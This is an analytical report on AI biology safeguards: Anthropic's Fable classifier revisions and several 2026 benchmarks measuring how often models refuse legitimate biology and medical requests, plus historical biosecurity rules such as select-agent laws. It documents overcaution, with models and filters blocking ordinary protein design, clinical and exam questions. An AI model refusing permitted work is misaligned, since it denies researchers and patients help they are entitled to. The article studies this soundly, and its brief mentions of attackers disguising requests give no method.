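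In August, Anthropic conceded the first complaint almost entirely. It had known that the block would frustrate legitimate users and produce many false positives, and had accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. As evidence of the danger, it cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, and added that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. These points address who might misuse the model. Anthropic repeated its conclusion about how much the model would help them, but gave no test results that a sceptic could examine.

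### The August rewrite

Anthropic spent several weeks revising the classifier. It first added detailed descriptions of benign uses to the constitution. It then asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, though it has not named the experts or said what they altered.

Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised rules. A new exception for classroom biology has little effect until the training data includes classroom questions marked as allowed. Anthropic retrained the classifier on this data and tested whether it still triggered on harmful content and dual-use research but blocked fewer ordinary questions.

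The new version went live on 6 August in Anthropic's apps and developer platform, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Fable still passed dual-use research questions to another model, which by then was Opus 5. The researchers who had the most to gain from Fable therefore benefited least from the revision, which mostly helped people whom Opus could already serve well.

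### The safety margin

Anthropic illustrated the change with a diagram that arranges biology requests in a line, from clearly benign to clearly harmful. Dual-use requests sit next to the harmful ones, and the safety margin lies between the dual-use and clearly benign requests. At launch, the classifier's boundary was so far towards the benign end that the margin included a great deal of ordinary biology. In August, Anthropic moved the boundary closer to the dual-use requests but kept some margin.

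A margin makes sense because classifiers misjudge some requests. If the boundary ran exactly along the edge of dual-use research, every restricted request that looked slightly more innocent than it was would get through. Attackers who disguise their work as ordinary research would try to exploit this. However, the margin also blocks people whose harmless questions resemble restricted ones.

Anthropic says the new classifier is also better at telling benign from dual-use requests. If so, it could use a thinner margin without missing more of the requests it is meant to block. The diagram is only an illustration and doesn't show how much harmless biology the remaining margin contains.

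### What the 85% figure leaves out

In Anthropic's testing, the revision reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic says it still restricts dual-use research. If the new classifier doesn't miss much of that restricted content, most of the eliminated fallbacks must have blocked content that Anthropic had no lasting reason to withhold.

In August, Anthropic reported an 85% drop in biology-related fallbacks in general. But according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be roughly right if elementary and medical questions had caused nearly all the fallbacks, which is plausible because many more people ask about symptoms than about protein structure. Under the September description, however, the figure doesn't measure how the revision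 affected researchers.

The more serious omission is the rate of missed hazards. Fewer fallbacks are an improvement only if the classifier still catches what it should, since switching it off would eliminate fallbacks altogether. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no recall figure for either version alongside the 85% reduction.

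A nurse might now see hardly any blocks while a toxicologist sees as many as before, and the average would not show that difference. Anthropic also didn't publish the starting rate, so readers can't use the percentage fall to work out how many blocks remain.

### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1, released in September, kept the same division. It answers everyday biology and medical questions, while requests about life-sciences research and development go to Opus models. Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity rules more substantially in that release, by letting the public use Fable to find software vulnerabilities. It reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because of that change. In biology, it directed professionals to an access programme.

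On its help page, Anthropic also lists biology among three categories "where our false positive rates are lowest as of September 2026". To make organised attacks on the safeguards harder, it charges for requests in these categories that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. It doesn't charge for these blocks in the remaining categories, such as cybersecurity.

The page gives no rates, so "lowest" is only a comparison with Anthropic's other classifiers. The statement may well be true but mean little to a virologist, because blocks on her dual-use questions, which she may also have to pay for, do not necessarily count as false positives.

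Fable 5.2, the current version, followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with strong biology safeguards on the public model. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

The effect of Fable's safeguards is barely visible in an average benchmark score. In the results Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a test of scientific research by AI agents. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

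In a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, running without safeguards, scored 82.6%. Anthropic has justified fallbacks partly by saying that the second model is much weaker at biology. If Anthropic made Opus 5.5 the fallback, that reason would hardly apply to protein design, and protection there would depend mainly on Opus's own safeguards.

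## Tests of how often models refuse legitimate biology

In 2026, several research groups published tests that show how different companies' models treat legitimate biology. A developer's own figures can't show this, and neither can a smaller, informal quiz like the one that tested Fable 5 on 120 exam questions. The best tests include both requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer. If a test had only the first kind, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

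In one test, most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, while in another, the strictest system refused 74% of tasks adapted from published research. Much of this gap comes from disagreement about which requests count as legitimate.

### BioTIER: questions about biology

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents 542 questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the questions by hand, and the set includes only those on which reviewers reached consensus over three rounds.

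| Tier | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance, the narrow set of highest-risk topics | 249 | Nobody, except vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers, but not the general public |
| Related Biology, which is harmless | 144 | Everyone |

Of the 144 harmless questions, 60 are deliberately close to the boundary, on subjects such as virus life cycles, epidemiology and the history of weapons programmes. The other 84 cover ordinary biology, such as immunology and biochemistry.

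SecureBio put each question to each model ten times, as a single message and without tools. A response counted as a refusal if the company's filter blocked it. Otherwise, three small AI models judged by majority vote whether the response contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings attached still counted as an answer, but a general reply that avoided the question counted as a refusal. The judges agreed with one another about 96% of the time.

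Between April and July 2026, SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. On the two higher-risk tiers combined, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many models also failed to recognise one subject as dangerous. SecureBio withheld the subject's name.

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and several other Claude models answered between 86% and 90%. SecureBio's plain-language account, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, calls the refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode" and attributes it to misjudgements about borderline risks.

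The detailed results mostly support that explanation. Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 of the 60 questions near the boundary in at least seven of ten attempts. But it also refused 10 of the 84 ordinary questions, or about one in eight, including some about protein engineering and structural biology, so the problem isn't limited to borderline questions. Opus 4.7 refused 21 of the questions near the boundary and 7 of the ordinary ones.

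BioTIER also provides some of the best evidence that a developer can block more dangerous requests without blocking more harmless ones. Between May and July, SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for high-risk requests rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, with nearly all of the July refusals coming from a filter outside the model. The share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Over the same period, high-risk refusals fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20, although the models' names stayed the same.

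The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer run with 13 models. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, the second-highest rate, and responded as expected to 97.2% of the harmless questions, the lowest rate. The next-lowest model scored 97.7%, a difference of less than one question in 144.

A model could score 99% on the harmless questions and still be nearly useless to a virologist who needs help with experiments but lacks verified access. These questions are generally shorter and more conceptual than the high-risk ones, so they mainly test whether a model will explain biology. Much of the practical virology is in the middle tier, where BioTIER counts a refusal as correct for the general public.

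### BioSecBench-Refusal: research tasks

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on research work. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks, each based on a published study, and 46 fictional tasks that resemble real research but conceal a hazard. Most tasks come with data files, and the model works as an agent that can open the files and run code before it answers.

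The researchers tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI with the software that ran it as an agent. Each configuration attempted every task three times, and 4,627 of the 5,136 attempts produced a result that the researchers could score.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards, and Claude Opus models were the strictest on both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards.

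In most configurations, the provider's filter blocked far more tasks than the model declined. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model could reason about them, and the model declined only another 4%. Such a test can't show how the model would have handled the tasks that the filter blocked.

To study the models' own judgement, the researchers asked them to decide whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. In one configuration, GPT-5.5's filter again stopped 40% of the routine tasks, and the model rejected a further 20%, or a third of those that reached it. GPT-5.5 and Grok models rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they received the tasks as normal requests. The gain is small, and asking a model to look for danger probably also makes it reject more legitimate work. Wintermute and colleagues call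 these estimates preliminary.

LatchBio, the San Francisco company whose platform ran the benchmark, later reported a more encouraging result. An updated version of Grok 4.6 was the only model to refuse more than half of the hazards and answer more than half of the routine tasks. Almost all its refusals came from the model itself. An earlier version with the same name had done worse. LatchBio gave no exact rates, so the updated version could still be refusing nearly half of the routine tasks.

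### Do refusals follow the wording?

Wintermute and colleagues argue that refusals follow a request's surface wording rather than its underlying biology. They base this partly on a strong correlation (r = 0.91) between how often the 16 configurations refused routine tasks and how often they refused hazardous ones.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would also appear if some companies were stricter than others overall, whatever triggered their filters. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks supports the argument better, but the design of the test made that outcome likely. Many routine tasks contain words that might trigger a filter, while the experts wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious trigger words. The benchmark is therefore a hard test of whether safeguards can distinguish hazardous from routine biology when keywords are misleading, but it can't show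 whether filters in everyday use block more legitimate requests than dangerous ones.

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* gives more direct evidence about wording. LatchBio ran six freely available safety classifiers, without a chatbot, on 40 of the routine tasks. Llama Guard 4 refused 22, Qwen3Guard refused 14, and WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard refused 11 each. Every task that most of the classifiers refused involved a well-known disease or hazard, though the work was defensive or basic research.

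Most of these are general-purpose classifiers, so they may behave quite differently from the specialised ones at Anthropic or OpenAI. LatchBio acknowledges that it can't trace a commercial provider's block to a particular safeguard, because the user sees the same refusal whichever safeguard caused it.

### RefusalBench: the same task with different proteins

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task nearly constant and varies its target. It contains 47 sets of three requests, most of them about designing proteins on a computer. In each set, the benign request concerns a human protein. The borderline request concerns a protein from a pathogen that requires high containment or that the World Health Organization prioritizes. The dual-use request concerns a toxin, or a protein from an organism that is on the US select agent list or requires the highest containment.

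In May 2026, the researchers sent all 141 requests to 19 models, five times each. Three AI judges classified most of the responses. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the benign requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third. The remaining 13 models refused 6% or less.

Weidener and colleagues argue that a model's overall refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. They prefer Youden's J, which here is the share of dual-use requests refused minus the share of benign requests refused. A model that separated the two perfectly would score 1, and one that refused both equally often would score 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, because it refused 81.7% of dual-use requests and 3.0% of benign ones. Kimi K2.6 refused the most requests overall but scored 0.038.

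On RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the benign requests and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, but both refused every dual-use request. Youden's J therefore fell from 0.667 to 0.234. By this measure, Anthropic made the model less useful without any gain in safety. The stricter safeguards may still have stopped more attempts to get around them, but RefusalBench didn't test that.

On the live leaderboard for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign requests, a lower share than its predecessor. Two of the three judges had changed since the original study, but this probably has little effect on the result, because most Claude refusals in that study came from Anthropic's filter and never reached the judges.

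RefusalBench also found a difference in refusals that the names of dangerous pathogens can't explain. When the target was a harmless human protein, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. The safeguards may have been reacting to the kind of work or to words associated with design. Weidener and colleagues didn't test rephrased requests, so they can't rule out an effect of wording.

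*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of practical biology skills, recorded a similar difference. Three Claude models refused in more than half of their attempts at a DNA design task, but hardly any model refused to program a laboratory robot.

### Medical questions

Models also refuse some medical questions, which should be the easiest to allow. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (July 2026) tested Fable on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases. Fable refused questions about basic anatomy, physiology and pharmacology, as well as typical cases of inherited metabolic disease.

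The study does not determine the cause of the refusals. It notes that this material looks nothing like the dual-use research Anthropic said it was targeting, and that the refusal rates were well above Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions. The comparison with that figure is misleading because it covered sessions on every subject. The most likely cause is the original biology classifier, which Anthropic replaced in August, so these results probably don't describe Fable today.

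Refusals can also lower a model's score on knowledge tests. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a study of how researchers test AI agents in biology, points out that standard multiple-choice tests don't distinguish between an answer blocked by a filter and a lack of knowledge. A hospital that compared models by their exam scores could mistake a strict filter for poor medical knowledge.

*Health-ORSC-Bench*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, is a much larger test, with 31,920 harmless prompts that lie close to a safety boundary. They built it using an automated process with human checks, and it covers seven areas of health, including self-harm and medical misinformation. It also measures whether models can give safe, general guidance when a full answer would be risky. The test isn't about biological weapons, so it provides little evidence about biology classifiers. But the paper notes that people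 who are repeatedly refused may turn to less reliable sources, a harm that the biology tests don't measure.

### What each test counts as legitimate

The next table compares the results of Marshall and colleagues with those of Weidener and colleagues for six models both groups tested. The BioTIER figures for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from the May runs.

| Model | BioTIER: harmless questions refused | BioTIER: high-risk requests refused | RefusalBench: benign requests refused | RefusalBench: dual-use requests refused |
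|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 96.4% | 32.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 95.5% | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 67.2% | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% to 5% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 2% or less | 45.5% | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 2% or less | Under 30% | 91.5% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.5 looks permissive in BioTIER and very strict in RefusalBench. The most likely reason is that BioTIER's harmless questions mostly ask for explanations, while RefusalBench asks for workable plans. OpenAI's limits on practical detail would produce such a gap. But OpenAI's 2025 taxonomy restricts detailed help with agents that replicate, and the benign requests in RefusalBench concern human proteins, which do not replicate. Unless OpenAI has unpublished rules that cover this work, many of GPT-5.5's refusals were probably errors by the company's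 own standards.

The results for Kimi K2.6 are harder to reconcile. It answered nearly every harmless question in BioTIER and most of the high-risk ones, yet refused almost everything in RefusalBench. The difference in questions seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The two groups may have used the model through different services, one of which added its own filter, but neither paper explains the gap. Until someone explains it, Kimi's score in either test deserves little weight.

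The tests can also score the same refusal in opposite ways. Suppose a team asks a model to help design a protein that neutralises a snake toxin, as a step towards an antivenom. In BioSecBench-Refusal this could be a routine task, because scientists have published similar research, so a refusal would count against the model's usefulness. In RefusalBench it would be a dual-use request, because the target is a toxin, and a refusal would improve the model's score. In BioTIER's middle tier, which covers dual-use research, the right response depends on who is asking.

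Each definition has a weakness. RefusalBench relies on fixed rules about the target, which anyone can reproduce but which share the faults of official pathogen lists. BioSecBench-Refusal relies on publication. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", and say that a model that refuses them applies a stricter standard than scientific journals do. A developer could reasonably choose a stricter standard, because an AI agent can adapt a method to a user's own materials and help when the method fails, whereas a journal only reports it.

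Rankings also depend on which requests count as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 extra requests with an openly harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these but only 17% of the dual-use requests. Its Youden's J is therefore 0.922 with the openly harmful requests and 0.132 with the dual-use ones. The paper mainly uses the dual-use score, but the live leaderboard uses the openly harmful one, which puts Gemini third.

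### From a benchmark to a laboratory

Benchmark results don't show how often a working biologist will meet a refusal, because the developers deliberately chose difficult or sensitive requests. Some developers also had strong views about refusals before they published. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, who helped to write BioSecBench-Refusal, describes his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". Such views don't make the results wrong, but outsiders can't easily check the choice of tasks, because the team has published only two of the benchmark's 107 tasks to avoid spreading hazardous material.

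The samples are also small. Weidener and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 82% for Opus 4.7's refusal rate on benign requests, but this treats 235 responses as independent when they come from only 47 requests. If a model usually responds the same way each time it receives a request, the interval for protein-design work in general is closer to 64% to 89%. A 40% refusal rate on 61 routine tasks has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The tests can distinguish a very strict model from a very permissive one, but many of the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

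The scoring rule can matter just as much. Weidener and colleagues give DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on benign requests as 0.4% in their main results and 11.9% in a supplement. The higher figure apparently includes empty, unfinished or irrelevant responses. Such responses don't help a scientist, but they aren't evidence of a strict safety policy.

Models change faster than studies of them are published. None of the three main studies covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and the July retests showed that a model's score can change by 28 percentage points in under two months while its name stays the same. SecureBio runs a public tracker for this reason. For a scientist choosing a model, a recent test with a small set of questions is probably more useful than a thorough study of a model that has since been replaced.

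Results also depend on how people reach a model. The researchers used the companies' programming interfaces, and an app or an approved research account may have different safeguards. The background instructions a tool's developer gives the model can also affect refusals. When Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative sets of these instructions, the overall refusal rates of the two Claude models they tested varied by less than 7 percentage points. The rates of the three models from other companies varied by 27 to 87 points, and these models refused most when instructed to decline anything doubtful.

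The tests also count some refusals as failures even though the developer intended them. GPT-5.5's 44% refusal rate on routine tasks probably includes both mistaken refusals and refusals caused by OpenAI's deliberate limits on practical virology, but the share of each is unknown.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that companies publish results on shared benchmarks, including false-positive rates on benign requests and separate figures for each category of biological risk. It also recommends separate results for each major way a company offers a model, since safeguards can differ between them. This would make companies easier to compare, but companies would first have to agree on which requests are benign.

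## Measured effects on medicine and agriculture

Refusal rates measure how often AI safeguards block questions, but not whether those blocks delay experiments, leave drug candidates untested or keep livestock from being vaccinated. Measuring these effects would require comparing similar projects with and without the blocks, or the same field before and after a rule changed. The evidence on AI safeguards in medicine consists mostly of complaints, individual cases and company test results, which don't provide this comparison. Laboratory biosecurity rules are much older, and researchers have compared at least two fields before and after such rules took effect.

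### Clinical and public-health questions

One well-documented case comes from clinical metagenomics, in which a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find the cause of an infection. In September 2026, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick wanted a report on why a method for removing human cells from such samples works. A colleague's blog post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), records how Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and four leading open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) handled the request.

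Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other models all wrote the report, taking between 3 and 27 minutes. Quick gave 85% to the reports from two of the open-weight models and 75% to the one from Opus 5. One of the two best reports took three and a half minutes and cost five cents.

The block delayed this team by only a few minutes. Its safety benefit was probably just as small, because anyone could get the answer elsewhere. One prompt and one judge can't establish which model is best at biology, but the case shows that how much a block hinders scientists depends heavily on what else they can use. A post on bede.im also criticizes Claude's safeguards as erratic and says that Opus once refused a question about the structure of DNA. Erratic restrictions are harder for a laboratory to plan around than known ones.

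*When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research* describes a higher-stakes case in Nigeria, where the federal government called on researchers to develop a vaccine after Lassa fever resurged. The writer, whose laboratory designs vaccines using viruses that infect bacteria, asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for guidance on the design steps. The experience led the writer to ask what happens when safeguards against biological harm also restrict work to prevent disease.

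Lassa virus is on the US Select Agent list, so its name alone might trigger a filter, and a small laboratory may have no specialist to ask instead. But one reported case can't show whether a blocked request will delay a vaccine, because years of testing follow the design stage.

### Drug development

Some of the angriest complaints about Claude Fable 5 came from people who work on AI for medicine. pharmaphorum quoted Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, who mocked the launch restrictions: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Part of his complaint concerned help with AI research, not biology, and he didn't describe a project that the restrictions had delayed. Researchers also objected to Anthropic's plan to make some of the downgrades invisible, which it soon dropped. Laboratories couldn't have recorded interruptions they didn't notice, so the effect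 on research would have been almost impossible to measure.

When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, it said that researchers in biology and chemistry could use only its Opus models for now, because Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug development. The announcement includes no estimate of what those researchers lose.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports results that allow a rough estimate for one task, designing small proteins that bind tightly to a target, as many medicines do. Two models designed the proteins, and two outside companies made and tested them. When the models worked on many targets in one session, 26.7% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs bound successfully, compared with 22.6% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The usual rate is 10% to 15%. Opus 4.8 also succeeded on a target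 that Mythos Preview failed on, a protein involved in inflammation that several major drugs block.

These results suggest that a protein designer whose request Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8 at launch would still have had a very capable tool. However, Mythos Preview is older than the model behind Fable 5, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and that model may have been wider than these results show. Mythos Preview also reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, but Anthropic tried Opus 4.8 on only three targets that way.

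The fallback model's own safeguards may matter more than its weaker ability. Opus 4.8 refused more than half of RefusalBench's benign requests, most of which concern protein design. If Fable blocked a scientist's request and Opus then refused it, the scientist would get none of the benefit that Anthropic measured.

If Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster, as Anthropic claims, anyone without access faces a much larger loss. But Anthropic sells the model, and its estimate covers only some early steps. If those steps take six months of a ten-year development programme, making them ten times faster would save a little over five months, or less than 5% of the total. Anthropic itself notes that finding a good binder is only the beginning of developing a drug, and that many of the delays have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability.

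The stakes are smaller still for routine work. In a second experiment, Opus 5 analysed a contract laboratory's raw data on the identity and purity of a compound in under 25 minutes, and its purity figure matched the laboratory's to within a tenth of a percentage point. A chemist typically needs between half an hour and an hour to do this. A filter that wrongly blocked such a request would set the chemist back less than an hour, though the lost time would add up for a company with thousands of samples.

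### Agriculture

None of this evidence concerns farming. A veterinary virologist would presumably meet the same blocks on Fable as one who studies human disease, because Anthropic's list of restricted fields includes virology without limiting it to human viruses. Pesticide research and food safety overlap with toxicology, which is also on the list. Plant pathologists study organisms that appear on official lists of dangerous agents.

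The possible loss is substantial, because Anthropic's crop-protection exercise suggested that the model behind Fable 5 can partly make up for missing specialists, which would help a plant-health service that has few of them. But this is an inference from the wording of the categories and one test of ability, neither of which shows how often a filter stops a vet, plant breeder or food inspector, or how that affects their work. The laboratory rules, especially those on the cattle disease brucellosis, provide better evidence of measured effects on agriculture.

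### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people in the United States. Congress responded with two laws on select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a federal list. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people from possessing them, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register any of these agents they held and their staff to pass security checks.

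In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined the laws' effects by analysing research on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus published before and after the laws. Morse (2015) reports in *Pathogen Security*, a review of the rules, that the team excluded papers the laws wouldn't affect, such as review articles, and took funding figures from two research databases. The team used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the select agent rules don't cover, as a control.

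The number of papers on both select agents rose after 2002, but funding rose much faster. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

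Dias and colleagues summarised this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But research on the control organism also became about 50% more expensive per paper, which the laws can't explain. Adjusted for that general rise, the increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and only 1.5-fold for Ebola.

Even the adjusted figures probably overestimate the laws' effect. Morse points out that the study didn't account for the kind of research involved, the rising price of laboratory animals or the expense of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their salaries from grants, although that should have affected the control as well. The surge in funding may itself have lowered output per dollar, if much of the money went into new projects that took years to produce papers. Morse's objections are sound, although he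 had some stake in defending the rules. He worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the programme, and had co-chaired the committee that designed the first version of the rules.

Scientists' accounts suggest that the laws caused at least part of the increase. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, a news article about the study, Casman says some researchers told her that the paperwork had doubled the time their work took and that they had spent research money on guards, walls and security cameras. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army institute, said that she waited about a month in 1998 for permission to enter its highest-containment laboratory, but that by 2010 new staff needed six to nine months to enter even a lower-containment one. She had also tried for nine months to get a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier. The Army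 had added its own rules, so the federal laws were not the only cause.

Several of the feared harms didn't appear. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports that scientists didn't leave en masse, US institutions kept collaborating with each other, and no small group of institutions came to control the field. More new scientists entered select agent research, though many didn't stay. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola.

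Survey results are similarly mixed. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research funds to pay for security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Scientists who complain about a safeguard may therefore still support it.

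The benefits are even harder to measure than the costs. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories sent the government 727 reports of possible losses or releases of select agents, none of which concerned a theft. There was one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. The rules may have prevented theft, or hardly anyone may have been trying to steal a pathogen. If nobody uses a chatbot to make a weapon, its developers have the same difficulty telling whether their safeguards were the reason.

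### Funding pauses and suspended grants

In October 2014, the United States government also paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while it worked out new rules. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had exempted some of the affected projects. The exemptions suggest that the initial category was wider than necessary, but they don't show how much harm the delay did.

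In 2025, the government allowed less room for exceptions. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), which followed President Trump's executive order of 5 May, announced that the agency would refuse new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and intended to suspend ongoing funding. In a later notice, NIH (2025) told everyone it funded to check their projects by 30 June and ruled out exceptions for work it judged to meet the definition of such research. Scientists who broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). That penalty gives scientists a strong incentive to report doubtful projects.

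NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them in its *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions*. Many of these 22 or more projects were basic studies of how the bacterium interacts with the human immune system, aimed at finding new targets for drugs and vaccines. An NIH official's letter to the White House listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

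NIH's account of how it chose the projects shows how a category can grow in practice. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency said that staff at its infectious-disease institute first identified every project that could fall under the definition, then removed those they judged to fall outside it. Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, overruled them and ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

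The staff had been acting as the second stage of a two-stage classifier. Without their judgement, a possible match was enough to stop a project. An independent second review would have avoided suspending every possible match, while meeting the objection NIH could raise that staff shouldn't decide which of their own institute's grants escape a presidential order.

The count of suspended awards is solid evidence that the order interrupted medical research, but it doesn't measure lost treatments. Some projects may since have resumed, and basic research on tuberculosis often takes many years to produce a drug, if it ever does. Still, a laboratory can suffer lasting harm even if its funding returns, because trained staff may have left by then.

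### How *Brucella* came off the Select Agent list

*Brucella* bacteria cause brucellosis, which people can catch from infected cattle, pigs, goats and wildlife such as bison. Three species were on the Select Agent list because officials considered them a potential threat to people and livestock. Vets and livestock owners wanted them off the list because the security rules were making the naturally occurring disease harder to fight.

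APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), the final rule from the US agriculture department's animal and plant health agency, concludes that the rules had "effectively prohibited" vaccine trials that relied on natural transmission, in which researchers put vaccinated animals in with naturally infected ones to see whether the vaccine works. Few couriers would carry the bacteria, and high shipping costs discouraged laboratories from sharing samples. State vets and livestock groups added that existing tests sometimes gave false positives, which could threaten a farm's business, and that the rules were delaying better tests.

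Supporters of removal also argued that *Brucella* would make a poor weapon. Brucellosis rarely kills people or spreads between them, and antibiotics can treat it. Modern farming limits its spread between herds. The bacteria also occur naturally around the world, so securing laboratory samples does less to stop a determined attacker from getting the bacteria than it would for an eradicated virus.

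The case for keeping the species on the list is harder to reconstruct from public documents. According to Morse, the officials who drew up the original list considered whether anyone had turned an agent into a weapon, how it affected human health and what treatments existed. The Department of Health and Human Services asked in 2015 whether to remove the three species and formally proposed removing them in January 2016. A year later, in its final rule (2017), it decided not to go ahead "at this time", citing technical input from experts, public comments and the recommendations of federal advisory groups. The advisers may have had security concerns that never entered the public debate.

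The health department tried again in 2020. Of the 335 comments it received, 325 supported removing at least one of the species and two wanted to keep them, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). When it formally proposed the change in 2024, all 37 comments on the subject were in favour.

The agriculture department held its own consultation in 2024 and received 55 comments in favour and two against. One opponent wanted to wait for a vaccine and cited an incident abroad in which, the commenter claimed, more than 300 veterinary workers had caught or been exposed to the disease while vaccinating cattle. The other claimed that the cattle disease wasn't real. Neither made much of a security argument. The near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who answer such consultations are mostly those whom the rules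 hinder, while members of the public who might benefit if the rules prevented an attack have little reason to write in.

Both departments published their final rules on 17 December 2024, and the three species came off the list on 16 January 2025. The agriculture department also removed a virus that kills horses and a crop disease. One commenter objected to removing the horse virus because no vaccine was available in the United States. APHIS replied that, under the law, listing depends on whether someone is likely to use an agent as a weapon, and not only on whether it causes a deadly disease. The virus needs insects to spread it, which makes a deliberate outbreak difficult.

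When officials removed *Brucella* from the list, they dropped the security rules that had hindered research the most but kept the ordinary safety measures. Official guidance still recommends high-containment laboratories for work with the bacteria, anyone moving them needs a permit, and outbreaks in livestock must still be reported.

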